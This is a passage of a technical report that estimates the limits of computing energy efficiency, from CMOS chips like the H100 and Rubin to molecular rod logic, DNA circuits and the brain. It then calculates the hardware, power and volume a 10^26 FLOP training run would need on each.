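A data centre performs fewer operations per joule than its chips do, because it also has to power processors, networks and cooling. Nvidia advertises a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips and a total of 1.6 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second. That is 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/J, or 28% less than the chip alone. The real loss may be greater, since Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the AI chips' share of a data centre's power at about 40%. At that share, a site full of Rubins would achieve about 9 × 10^11 FLOP/J.

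### How fast efficiency is improving

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, reports that leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year and double in efficiency about every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, while a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. In Epoch AI's own example, the Nvidia B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which implies a doubling time between the two, at 2.5 years. Forecasts should therefore use both rates.

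The pace also depends on the number format. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit efficiency rose by only 57% in four years, a rate that would double it in about six years. Efficiency with 8-bit numbers rose much faster. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision doubles a chip's speed, so the H100 should reach about 2.8 × 10^12 8-bit FLOP/J. Rubin reaches 9.7 × 10^12, or 3.4 times as much, which implies a doubling time of a little over two years.

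Chip designers have put most of their recent effort into low-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI thinks this source of improvement is almost used up, since common number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. The Commission counts every operation equally, so a developer who could train entirely in 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin would get almost nine times as many countable operations per joule as with 16-bit arithmetic.

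### A model of where CMOS stops

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient a processor could become if engineers kept refining present transistor technology. They chose 4-bit operations because these need the least energy, and divided the energy of each operation into two parts:

energy = (Q × N) + (C × L × V² × N)

The first part is the energy used to switch transistors, where Q is the heat released per switch and N is the number of transistors that switch during one operation. The second part is the energy used to charge the wires between them, where C is the capacitance of each metre of wire (the charge it stores per volt), L is the length of wire charged per switch and V is the supply voltage. Nobody knows how far engineers can improve any of these, so Ho and colleagues gave each a range of values.

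| Quantity | Present chips | Range in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | At least 10^-16 J for a logic gate | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J |
| Switches per 4-bit operation (N) | Not estimated | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (C) | 2 × 10^-10 F/m | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F/m |
| Wire length per switch (L) | About 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Supply voltage (V) | About 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

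The range for energy per switch is about 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit. The lower end is probably too optimistic, because a switch at that energy would fail about once in a thousand operations. A very reliable switch needs 60 kT (2.5 × 10^-19 joules), or about 87 times Landauer's limit, which is near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

To estimate the number of switches, Ho and colleagues started from a published circuit for multiplying two 4-bit whole numbers. It has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, which need 368 transistors in total. They reduced this to 300 to allow for a tighter design. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors usually switch in each clock cycle, which gives a minimum of 30 switches.

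The maximum of 3,000 allows for ten times as many transistors, to control the multiplier and keep it fast and reliable, and assumes nearly all of them switch. Overheads of this size seem realistic given the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still ten times the 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

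Ho and colleagues also considered leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are idle. With older transistor designs, 80 billion transistors would leak about 520 watts, most of the H100's power budget. The fin-shaped transistors that manufacturers adopted in the 2010s can cut this to about a hundredth of a watt, so they left leakage out of their model.

### Why wires matter as much as transistors

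Shrinking a transistor reduces the energy it takes to switch, but shrinking a wire's cross-section barely changes its capacitance per unit length. Ho and colleagues found that this capacitance stayed at around 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry reports from 2007 to 2022. Chips have also gained more wire, and a modern chip contains kilometres of it. By 2004, wires already accounted for about half of chips' switching energy.

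Energy use also rises with the distance data travels. Ho and colleagues list typical figures for current hardware of about 150 femtojoules (1.5 × 10^-13 joules) for a 16-bit operation, 600 femtojoules (four times as much) to send a single bit across a chip, and around 5,000 to fetch one from main memory.

There are three obvious ways to lower capacitance, and each has a drawback:

- Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signals.
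- Better insulation between the wires could help by a factor of about four at most, since the standard material, silicon dioxide, is only about four times worse than empty space. The best insulators also tend to be too brittle for chip manufacturing.
- Spacing the wires further apart makes the chip larger, and at the H100's clock speed even light travels only 16 centimetres per cycle.

Ho and colleagues nevertheless allow for a tenfold reduction as the best case.

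Shorter wires are a more promising route. The H100's power consumption suggests that each switching transistor charges about 240 nanometres of wire, five times the spacing between transistor gates in a current process. The estimated range for future wire length assumes that this ratio will hold as transistors shrink. The upper end, 190 nanometres, is based on an industry roadmap in which gate spacing falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. The lower end assumes transistors 2.5 nanometres wide.

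Reducing the voltage saves the most energy, because the energy used depends on the square of the voltage. Going from 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the energy in the wires by a factor of 49. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but the difference between "on" and "off" would then be so small that error correction would probably cancel the saving. Studies of complete circuits find that the best voltage is around 0.2 volts, because below that circuits run more slowly and leak more energy during each operation. Ho and colleagues also cite an estimate of 0.5 volts for the practical minimum.

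At the logarithmic midpoint of every range, transistors use 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per operation and wires use 5.5 × 10^-17. A better switch without better wires could therefore cut the total by about half at most.

### The estimate and its uncertainty

Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew a random value from each range and calculated the efficiency for each set of values. Within a range, they treated every tenfold step as equally likely. They also let the quantities rise and fall together to varying degrees, because a change in wire length, for example, might affect the achievable voltage. They call this part of the method crude, but think ignoring such links would make the result look too certain.

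The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP/J, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. About two thirds of the probability should lie between 9 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/J. The mean is only half the efficiency calculated from the middle values, because in most draws either the wires or the transistors dominated the total energy use.

To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, since a simple multiplier's circuitry grows with the square of the number of digits. That gives 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J at 16-bit precision, 207 times the H100's efficiency. They estimated a 50% chance that improvement will stop by that point.

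The ranges are educated guesses, and Ho and colleagues describe the paper as a first attempt that aims only for the right order of magnitude. The number of switches is the most important guess, since its range spans a factor of 100 and it multiplies both halves of the formula. The published range for wires also contains an error, because the most favourable values multiply to 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, ten times the printed maximum. A later passage uses the higher figure. The error should not affect the mean, which is calculated from the individual quantities.

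A more serious weakness is that the model includes only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, which makes its estimate optimistic. At the estimated maximum efficiency, a 4-bit operation uses about 2 × 10^-16 joules, while fetching one bit from today's memory takes more than 20,000 times as much. A chip would have to perform tens of thousands of operations for every bit it fetched, or memory would use most of the energy. Running 4-bit operations at full speed, Rubin performs about 200 for every bit its memory can supply. Training reuses data heavily, so the ratio could rise, but memory would have to improve too. AMD already describes memory and data movement as growing constraints on AI.

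### What the model excludes

The model covers digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, and discard the energy of each switch. Ho and colleagues leave out several technologies that break one of these assumptions:

- **Reversible logic** recovers some of the charge instead of wasting it, as Vaire's Ice River chip does on a small scale.
- **Analog computing** represents numbers as continuous currents or voltages. A single component can then do the work of a multiplier with hundreds of transistors.
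- **Optical connections** carry data as light, which avoids charging a long wire.
- **In-memory computing** performs arithmetic where the data is stored, so fewer bits have to travel.
- **Engineered nanomaterials**, such as carbon nanotubes, could replace metal wires.

The figure of 4.7 × 10^15 is therefore an estimate for chips built the current way, and a different kind of silicon chip could exceed it. If a fab made such a chip, a government that tracks digital processors could add it to the same registry, provided the government knew which products to look for.

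### The room left for 2026 chips

Rubin is closer to the estimated maximum than the H100. The next table shows how much improvement remains and how long it would take at Epoch AI's two growth rates.

| Format | Rubin, FLOP/J | Estimated maximum, FLOP/J | Remaining improvement | Years at 40% a year | Years at a 2.7-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.2 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 130 times | 15 | 19 |
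| 4-bit | 1.9 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 240 times | 16 | 21 |

The two rows differ because Rubin uses about nine times as much energy for a 16-bit operation as for a 4-bit one, while the ratio in the model is sixteen. On these figures, CMOS would stop improving between about 2041 and 2048. The maximum is uncertain by a factor of five, which widens the range to roughly 2036 to 2054.

Progress could easily depart from the trend. It has slowed before. Ho and colleagues cite findings that the efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. Progress could also speed up through a feedback loop, described by Forethought, in which AI systems design better chips, which then run more capable AI systems.

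Cost may keep commercial chips well below the maximum energy efficiency. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and Ho and colleagues calculate that running it at full power for five years would use only about $3,000 of electricity. Lower voltages save energy but make transistors slower, and a buyer who paid that much for the hardware has little reason to give up speed to save electricity. Someone trying to hide a computer's heat might well accept slower chips.

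Forethought's estimate that about two orders of magnitude remain in the current paradigm comes from Ho and colleagues' factor of 200, so it does not independently support these figures. Forethought also estimates that roughly six orders of magnitude remain before Landauer's limit, but this leaves out the energy for reliability and wires. This second estimate still applies in 2026, because Rubin's 8-bit efficiency is almost exactly the 10^13 FLOP/J that Forethought started from.

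CMOS could reach only a small part of the efficiency range that Landauer's limit allows. By Ho and colleagues' rule for converting between number formats, the CMOS maximum is about 1.2 × 10^15 8-bit FLOP/J. That is about 120 times the efficiency of present chips, but about 25,000 times below Forethought's version of Landauer's limit. A computer that exceeded the CMOS maximum would need a technology outside the model, possibly one not made in a fab.

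### IBM's sub-1-nanometre chip

On 25 June 2026 IBM announced a fingernail-sized test chip with almost 100 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion on a piece of silicon several times larger. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM calls the test chip a 0.7-nanometre technology and says it is nearly twice as dense as its 2-nanometre chip of 2021.

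The name does not mean that the transistors are less than a nanometre apart. Ho and colleagues report that neighbouring gates in a "3-nanometre" process are about 48 nanometres apart. IBM gained much of its density by joining two wafers so that one layer of transistors sits on top of another, an arrangement it calls a nanostack.

Reports differ on how much energy the chip saves. Lee reports up to 70% greater efficiency than the 2-nanometre chip, or up to a 1.7-fold improvement. Greene (2026), in *'This is the next jump in technology'*, reports 70% less energy use than the current generation, or a 3.3-fold improvement. At Epoch AI's growth rates, the first gain would take one and a half to two years of ordinary progress and the second about four or five. If an AI chip as efficient as Rubin gained the full benefit, the estimated CMOS maximum would still be at least 40 times higher.

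Stacking could shorten some wires, one of the savings the model allows for. But both layers have to shed heat through the same surface. With twice as many transistors, each using 1.7 times less energy, a chip running at the same speed would give off about 18% more heat per square centimetre. IBM's Huiming Bu said the team was still working on thermal noise and on fitting the technology into existing high-performance systems.

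IBM hopes to start producing the nanostack within five years. It is still conventional CMOS, so it would let a manufacturer put more computing into each chip without changing where chips come from. IBM's method would also require a fab to bond two wafers precisely.

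## Designs and prototypes of computers far smaller than a chip

Engineers have designed molecular computers that would fit a processor into a cube 400 nanometres wide, but nobody has built one. The smallest working computers are ordinary silicon devices a few tenths of a millimetre long, and they use far more energy per operation than a large AI chip. Chemists can make DNA circuits without a chip fab, but a small one takes minutes to do what a chip does in nanoseconds.

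### Rod logic

Drexler set out the best-known design, rod logic, in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Each bit is the position of a sliding rod about one nanometre wide. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, explains the mechanism and gives Drexler's figures.

The rods have knobs and cross at right angles. Sliding one rod moves its knob into or out of the path of a knob on the other, so the first rod's position determines whether the second can move. Suppose two input rods cross an output rod, and each input rod blocks the output rod until slid to its 1 position. When the clock pushes the output rod, it moves only if both inputs are 1. If a moved output rod counts as 0 and a stationary one as 1, the three rods form a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. NAND gates alone are enough to build any logic circuit.

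The memory stores each bit as the position of a tiny ball. A spring-loaded rod resets the ball to 0, much as the piston does in Szilard's cylinder. To store a 1, an input rod pushes the ball back against the spring, and the machine can later recover the energy used in that push.

Drexler's benchmark processor has a million gates, 100,000 rods and 10,000 registers, which Freitas interprets as single-bit memories. It would have a mass of about 10^-16 kilograms, run at around a billion operations per second and use 60 nanowatts. It would execute roughly 10^16 instructions per joule and use roughly 10^12 watts per cubic metre.

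Each gate would release only 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, less than a two-hundredth of Landauer's limit, because moving a rod forwards and back erases nothing. The million gates together would therefore use 13 nanowatts. If all 10,000 registers reset on every cycle at Landauer's limit, they would use another 29 nanowatts. Most of the power in this design goes to things other than the logic. If Norton is right that every step must dissipate about 3 kT, and each gate had to dissipate that much separately, the gates would need 12 microwatts, about 200 times the power of the whole processor.

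The benchmark is a general-purpose processor that uses a million gates to carry out roughly one instruction per cycle, and an instruction is not equivalent to a FLOP. The same gates could instead form about a thousand 8-bit multipliers of around a thousand gates each. If each multiplication erased about 20 bits, Drexler's figures would allow roughly 10^19 8-bit operations per joule, about 10,000 times the estimated maximum for CMOS.

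A single processor would be easy to cool, but a solid cubic centimetre of them would give off about a megawatt, and ordinary cooling can remove only 600 watts. Drexler's branching pipes would have to carry coolant at close to the speed of sound. Mechanical signals are also slow, travelling through diamond at about 10 kilometres per second. Freitas estimates that electronic parts of similar size could switch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than mechanical ones.

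### Links and joints

*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2019) proposes a computer made only of stiff bars, called links, and the hinges between them. The design avoids sliding parts, which create friction, and doesn't need many kinds of part, which would make it hard to build.

The basic mechanism is a parallelogram of links that can stand upright, for 0, or lean over, for 1. A "lock" joins two of these parallelograms with a connecting bar. When one parallelogram leans, the connecting bar tilts out of parallel with the side bars of the other and jams it, so only one can lean at a time.

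A "balance" is a bar with a hinge in the middle and a lock attached to each end. The clock pushes on the middle, and if a lock holds one end still, the other end has to move. Merkle and colleagues show how to combine locks and balances into NAND gates, adders and memory. They also describe reversible gates.

Merkle and colleagues take their friction figure from a simulation by Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the friction of rotary joints in molecular machines*. The simulation models a hypothetical joint in which a part turns on single carbon bonds inside a rigid, diamond-like housing. Hogg and colleagues estimated the drag on the part from how it jiggled at room temperature, since the collisions that make it jiggle also slow its turning. From this drag, Merkle and colleagues calculate a loss of 2.4 × 10^-27 joules each time a joint turns by about 57 degrees at 100 megahertz.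 A lock has several joints and would lose about ten times as much, which is around 120,000 times less than Landauer's limit.

Merkle's group has claimed an efficiency of 10^21 FLOP/J for a molecular computer of this kind, at least 50 million times that of Nvidia's Rubin in any number format. The friction figure is low enough for this if each FLOP takes no more than about 40,000 lock movements. But the claimed efficiency leaves only 10^-21 joules per FLOP, about a third of the energy needed to erase one bit. Even with no other losses, the machine could erase only one bit for every three FLOP, so the program would have to undo nearly all its steps, as in Bennett's method.

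Friction is only one of the losses. Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022), in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, object that earlier mechanical designs have to start and stop their parts on every cycle, and would waste much more than kT unless they recovered the kinetic energy. Merkle and colleagues give enough detail to check this for their lock. The moving half has a mass of 9 × 10^-22 kilograms and reaches 6.3 metres per second, so its kinetic energy is about 1.8 × 10^-20 joules, or 4 kT, which is some 740,000 times the calculated friction loss.

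A spring could store this energy and return it, but some would be lost. The best cantilevers that Seet and colleagues cite, vibrating in a vacuum at similar frequencies, lose about 1/1,600 of their energy per cycle. At that rate a lock would lose 1.1 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, more than 400 times the friction, and the claimed efficiency would fall to about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/J. Seet and colleagues expect real gates to do worse than cantilevers. Slowing the clock would reduce the loss, because the energy of motion falls with the square of the speed.

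The clock would also lose energy, and Merkle and colleagues leave its design out of their paper. Frank and Shukla, who support reversible computing, list the minimum energy of a reversible machine at a given speed as an open theoretical question.

### Simulating molecular gates

Seet and colleagues avoided the problem of stopping and starting by designing parts so small that their driven motion adds little to their thermal jostling. They simulated the design by representing clusters of atoms as beads, joining the beads into rigid parts, and shaking the parts at random as surrounding air would. A rotating external field drives the gates and serves as their clock.

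They first checked the simulation against Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 per bit. As they slowed the clock, the work needed to overwrite a bit fell towards that limit, and running the process backwards recovered almost as much work.

Their NAND gate worked reliably at 1.44 gigahertz. It made no errors in 120,000 runs at room temperature or in another 120,000 at 1,192 kelvin, and errors appeared only at 1,788 kelvin. Gates connected directly to each other were much less reliable. At room temperature, a chain of two gave the wrong answer 4.6% of the time, and a chain of three 12.9%. A longer chain bends more, and the last gate moved before the signal from the first had fully arrived.

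Seet and colleagues fixed this by making each gate wait for the one before it and adding signal boosters. A chain of four gates then ran at 2.87 gigahertz without an error in 60,000 runs, even at 894 kelvin. They also built a half-adder, a circuit that adds two bits, from three gates. With extra boosters, it made no errors at up to 596 kelvin in 4,800 runs for each change of input. In both circuits the work rose roughly in proportion to clock speed, as the theory of reversible machines predicts.

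These results make molecular logic more plausible, but they are far from a working processor. The beads do not correspond to particular molecules, and the simulated parts are stiffer than real ones. The circuits have no lasting memory. The energy figures omit the drive that turns the external field, on the assumption that one drive could serve many circuits. A chain of gates also needs several drives with different timing. The 120,000 error-free runs show only that errors are rarer than about one in 40,000, whereas an AI training run might need a rate below one in 10^26.

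### Mechanical logic in the laboratory

Researchers have built small mechanical logic parts, though not a molecular computer. According to Freitas, engineers at the University of Minnesota made sliding logic gates about 30 micrometres long in 1990. In 1996 a group at IBM in Zurich used the tip of a scanning microscope to push carbon molecules one nanometre wide along a track, like beads on an abacus. That year another group made a reversible mechanical latch about 50 nanometres across.

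Larger versions of the link-and-joint computer would be easier to make but would lose the advantage of being small. Merkle and colleagues calculate that, with a commercial process for making silicon machinery, a device 2.8 centimetres square could hold the equivalent of 2,200 transistors, about as many as Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971. They also propose a demonstration model made from pegboard, bolts and 3D-printed parts.

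In May 2025, Merkle, Freitas and the chemist Damian Allis released a design for a molecular transistor with 7,694 atoms and a volume of about 47 cubic nanometres, described in Somewhereville's *Design Of A Molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)*. The transistor would switch electrically rather than mechanically, but it too exists only as a design.

### The smallest working computers

*A 0.04mm3 16nW Wireless and Batteryless Sensor System with Integrated Cortex-M0+ Processor* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a temperature sensor for use among living cells. The sensor measures 0.36 by 0.40 by 0.28 millimetres and contains a programmable processor with 4 kilobits of memory. A lamp powers and programs it and supplies an accurate clock, in addition to the sensor's own clock, which ticks 46 times a second.

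David Blaauw, whose University of Michigan group built the sensor, was unsure whether to call it a computer, because it loses its program and data when the light goes off. He called the question "a matter of opinion" in the university's *An even smaller world's smallest 'computer'* (2018). The group's earlier Micro Mote, which measures 2 by 2 by 4 millimetres, keeps its memory without outside power.

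The table compares the sensor with a slightly faster low-power processor, *NanoWattch*, and with two machines discussed earlier. The operations differ, because a clock cycle on the small processors carries out at most a simple instruction, and a FLOP would take many such instructions.

| Machine | Status | Speed | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's rod-logic processor | Calculated | 10^9 instructions per second | 10^16 |
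| Wu and colleagues' sensor | Built | 46 cycles per second | 3 × 10^9 |
| NanoWattch | Built | Up to 850 cycles per second | Up to 6 × 10^9 |
| Nvidia H100 | On sale | 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s | 1.4 × 10^12 |

The sensor uses little power because it does very little computation. Even if each cycle counted as a FLOP, matching one H100 would take more than 20 trillion sensors. Together they would draw about 340 kilowatts and fill 860 cubic metres, the volume of a large house.

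Tiny computers are inefficient because their transistors leak current even when they are not switching. At 46 cycles per second, each cycle lasts 22 milliseconds, and the leak continues throughout. Designers therefore use older fabrication processes, whose larger transistors leak less, and accept that fewer of them will fit.

The robots that the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan reported in 2025 involve the same compromise. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a programmable swimming robot that measures 0.21 by 0.34 by 0.05 millimetres, about a tenth of the sensor's volume. It runs on roughly 100 nanowatts and uses about 60 of them to swim. Solar cells cover most of the robot, according to the University of Michigan's *World's smallest programmable robots perform tasks* (2025).

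The robot's memory holds about 500 bits, enough for 32 instructions and a few numbers. The designers gave it special instructions, such as "measure the temperature" and "move for N cycles", so that useful programs would fit in so little space. With these it can seek out warmer water and report a temperature by wiggling. Lassiter and colleagues estimate that a newer fabrication process could increase the memory nearly a hundredfold if its transistors did not leak too much current. The memory would then hold about 50,000 bits, whereas a language model with a trillion parameters needs at least four trillion bits at 4-bit precision.

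A commercial fab made the robots' circuits using a 55-nanometre CMOS process. One order yields about 100 chips with more than 100 robots on each, at under a dollar per robot, and mass production might cut the price to a cent. Loose robots would be hard to count, so an inspector could count the wafers they came from instead.

### Computing with DNA

DNA computers do not need a fab, because chemists can synthesise strands with any chosen sequence and make huge numbers of identical copies. In the most common method, each gate is a double strand. An input strand attaches to a matching section of the gate and pushes off one of its strands, which then triggers the next gate.

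A ten-gate DNA circuit described in *Enzyme-driven triplex structure-based DNA logic circuits* (2025) calculates the square roots of four-bit numbers, rounded down to whole numbers. It gave the right answer for all 16 possible inputs, but the slowest reaction took up to 25 minutes to get halfway to completion. Ten gates on a silicon chip take less than a nanosecond.

The delay comes mainly from diffusion, since the strands have to drift through the liquid until they meet. According to *A general and scalable DNA nano-chip with a fully localized architecture* (2026), stray strands can also bind where they should not, and this probably gets worse as circuits grow. Several groups have tried to attach the gates to folded sheets of DNA so that signals have a shorter distance to travel. Accuracy is another obstacle. Most experiments take place in carefully prepared solutions, and the mixture of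 molecules in real samples could disrupt them, according to *Harnessing DNA computing and nanopore decoding for practical applications* (2024).

A test tube can hold trillions of copies of a DNA circuit, but copies in the same solution all receive the same input and produce the same answer. Using many strands in parallel is more useful when the strands differ. *A Localized Scalable DNA Logic Circuit System* (2025) recounts how Leonard Adleman used DNA in 1994 to find a route through seven cities, with different strands representing different routes. This method is poorly suited to training a language model, because training is a long series of steps, each of which depends on the results of the one before.

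### The brain as a comparison

The human brain is a much more capable computer. It grows from a single cell rather than being made in a fab, works at body temperature and uses about 20 watts. Its efficiency depends on how much computing it does, which is very uncertain because neurons do not perform floating-point operations. Researchers instead estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what the brain does.

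Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy is the most thorough attempt to estimate how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. One of its methods starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, and imitating its response takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

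| Brain's assumed speed | FLOP/J at 20 watts | Compared with Rubin at 8-bit precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^11 | About 20 times less efficient |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^13 | About 5 times more efficient |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 | About 500 times more efficient |

On the middle estimate, an H100 already matches the brain's speed with 35 times the power, so the brain is weak evidence that hardware can become much more efficient than present chips. It is better evidence about manufacturing, because it shows that chemistry alone can assemble a large, efficient computer from common ingredients. But a brain takes years to grow and cannot run an ordinary program. Some people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and those who can need several seconds.

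### How soon anyone could build a molecular computer

Chemists can already make DNA circuits in bulk, but these circuits are slow. Nobody can make the stiff, fast structures that Drexler and Merkle designed. Seet and colleagues say that current chemical synthesis cannot make their gates efficiently, and they expect efficient synthesis to remain impractical in the near future. Merkle and colleagues also acknowledge that manufacturing at this scale is hard, but argue that using only two kinds of part would make it easier.

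Drexler's benchmark processor would contain about five billion atoms if it were mostly carbon, so a microscope tip that placed one atom per second without mistakes would take about 160 years to build it. Bulk production would require either enormous numbers of tips working in parallel or molecules that assemble themselves into rigid machinery.

Energy would be a much smaller obstacle. Freitas quotes Drexler's estimate that making carbon-rich products atom by atom, with a process not designed to save energy, would take about 10^8 joules per kilogram. Making a gram of processors would take about 28 watt-hours, roughly what a laptop uses in an hour. If someone did develop the method, electricity use would not reveal a small workshop.

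Drexler published his design in 1992, and researchers have still not demonstrated a single gate of the kind he described, let alone a processor. This slow progress suggests that a working processor is still far off. The designs have become simpler and the simulations more detailed since 1992, so a shortage of ideas does not seem to be the main problem.

AI could shorten the wait by doing more of the research. The feedback loop that Forethought describes for chips could apply to molecular machines too. Some of the work is suited to computers. Seet and colleagues did not simulate a full adder, which adds three bits, because checking its 56 possible changes of input would have taken too much computing power. They expect larger circuits to be very hard for people to optimise and suggest using a search algorithm instead.

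Whether this makes a large difference depends on what is holding the field back. If the obstacle is design, AI might achieve in a few years what would otherwise take decades. If it is the lack of any tool that can build and test rigid molecular parts, researchers would still have to make that tool and run slow physical experiments with it. The record since 1992 suggests that the lack of tools is the obstacle. AI could help there too, for example by finding chemical reactions that produce stiffer parts or by automating laboratories, but nobody has yet shown that this leads to a working gate.

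Predicting the year such computers will be built would be little more than guessing. Experimental milestones would be more informative, starting with one molecular gate that works repeatedly, then several connected gates with memory, and then a way to make them by the billion. The first machines could be crude and still work. Freitas calculates that a mechanical processor with 2,000 gates, comparable to Intel's 1971 chip, could fit into a cube 33 nanometres wide. At a thousand cycles per second, it would process about 100,000 bits per second, so AI training would require enormous numbers of them.

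## What a training run at the threshold would need on each kind of hardware

A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29,000 H100s drawing 20 megawatts. Silicon chips at their estimated efficiency limit would need about 40 kilowatts for the same run, and an ideal machine at Landauer's limit would need a third of a watt. Better training methods reduce the hardware needed for a given capability, and most estimates suggest they do so faster than better chips do.

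### The run on chips now on sale

The length of the run sets the speed the machine needs, and the rest follows from the chip's data sheet.

1. There are 8.64 × 10^6 seconds in 100 days, so the machine has to average 1.16 × 10^19 FLOP/s.
2. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, it performs 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP/s.
3. Dividing the first speed by the second gives 29,200 chips.
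4. At 700 watts each, the chips draw 20.5 megawatts.
5. Over 2,400 hours they use 49 gigawatt-hours, about as much electricity as nearly 5,000 American homes use in a year.

If the chips account for 40% of the site's power, as Epoch AI estimates for AI data centres, the whole site would draw about 50 megawatts. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would need a tenth as many chips. Extending the 10^26 FLOP run to 1,000 days would also cut the number of chips to a tenth, but the run would use the same total energy as before.

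Nvidia rates its 2026 Rubin chip at 4 × 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts its power at about 1.8 kilowatts. At 40% utilisation, the run would take 7,200 Rubins, or about 100 racks. If the model still learned properly with 4-bit arithmetic throughout, 830 Rubins in 12 racks would be enough. That is one thirty-fifth of the number of H100s needed, and the run would count the same under the European Commission's rules.

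### The same run on better hardware

The table repeats the calculation for each kind of hardware. The last column gives the size of the smallest solid cube that could shed the heat at 100 watts per square centimetre, Frank and Knight's figure for ordinary cooling. Real machines would be larger.

| Hardware | Devices | Power | Energy | Smallest volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 16-bit | 29,200 chips | 20 MW | 49 GWh | 6 m³ |
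| Nvidia Rubin, 16-bit | 7,200 chips | 13 MW | 31 GWh | 3 m³ |
| Nvidia Rubin, 4-bit | 830 chips | 1.5 MW | 3.6 GWh | 120 litres |
| CMOS at its estimated limit, 16-bit | 57 to 11,700 chips | 40 kW | 96 MWh | 0.5 litres |
| Reliable switches at 60 kT, 1,000 erasures per operation | Depends on design | 2.9 kW | 6.9 MWh | 11 cm³ |
| Landauer's limit, 10,000 erasures per operation | Depends on design | 330 W | 800 kWh | 0.4 cm³ |
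| Landauer's limit, 10 erasures per operation | Depends on design | 0.33 W | 0.8 kWh | 0.013 mm³ |
| Rod logic, one instruction per FLOP | 12 billion processors | 1.2 kW | 2.8 MWh | 2.7 cm³ |

The Nvidia rows assume that chips draw full power while achieving 40% of their peak speed. The other rows assume no idle time. At 40% utilisation and full power, the machines in those rows would use two and a half times as much energy.

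The CMOS estimate fixes the run's power but not the number of chips. If designers used the extra efficiency to fit more computing into each 700-watt chip, the run would need 57 chips. If each chip kept the H100's speed and drew only 3.4 watts, it would need 11,700. The midpoint of Ho and colleagues' range for future wire lengths implies transistors about five times narrower than today's. About 24 times as many would then fit on a chip, and at the H100's clock speed the run would need roughly 500 chips. Efficient chips would therefore do more to hide a site's power use than to reduce the number of chips a developer must buy.

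At Landauer's limit, with ten erasures per operation, the run would use 2.9 million joules, about as much as a kettle uses in 25 minutes. This assumes almost perfect circuits. The row with reliable switches is a more plausible best case for an irreversible machine. That machine would give off about as much heat as a large electric heater.

A rod-logic computer for the run could be tiny, but it would have to be spread thin to stay cool. By the figures in Freitas, rod logic would execute 10^28 instructions per second per cubic metre, so the run would need only 1.2 cubic millimetres of it. As a cube, that logic would produce about 1,200 watts of heat but could shed less than 7. Spread over a cold plate in a film one micrometre thick, it would cover 12 square centimetres and stay cool.

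Counting an instruction as a FLOP could underestimate or overestimate the power a run needs. A general-purpose processor might need dozens of instructions for one floating-point multiplication. But dedicated 8-bit multipliers built from the same gates might reach 10^19 operations per joule, in which case the run would need about 1.2 watts.

Bremermann's limit is irrelevant at this scale. At one bit per FLOP, a machine running at the limit would need a mass of 8.5 × 10^-32 kilograms, about a tenth of the mass of an electron. At a thousand bits per FLOP, it would need a twentieth of the mass of a hydrogen atom.

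### Memory and data

A computer that trains a model also has to store it. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, which hold the parameter, the latest correction to it and running averages of past corrections. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 16 terabytes, or 1.3 × 10^14 bits, plus space for intermediate results. A Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 56 of them could hold the 16 terabytes, regardless of how fast they do arithmetic.

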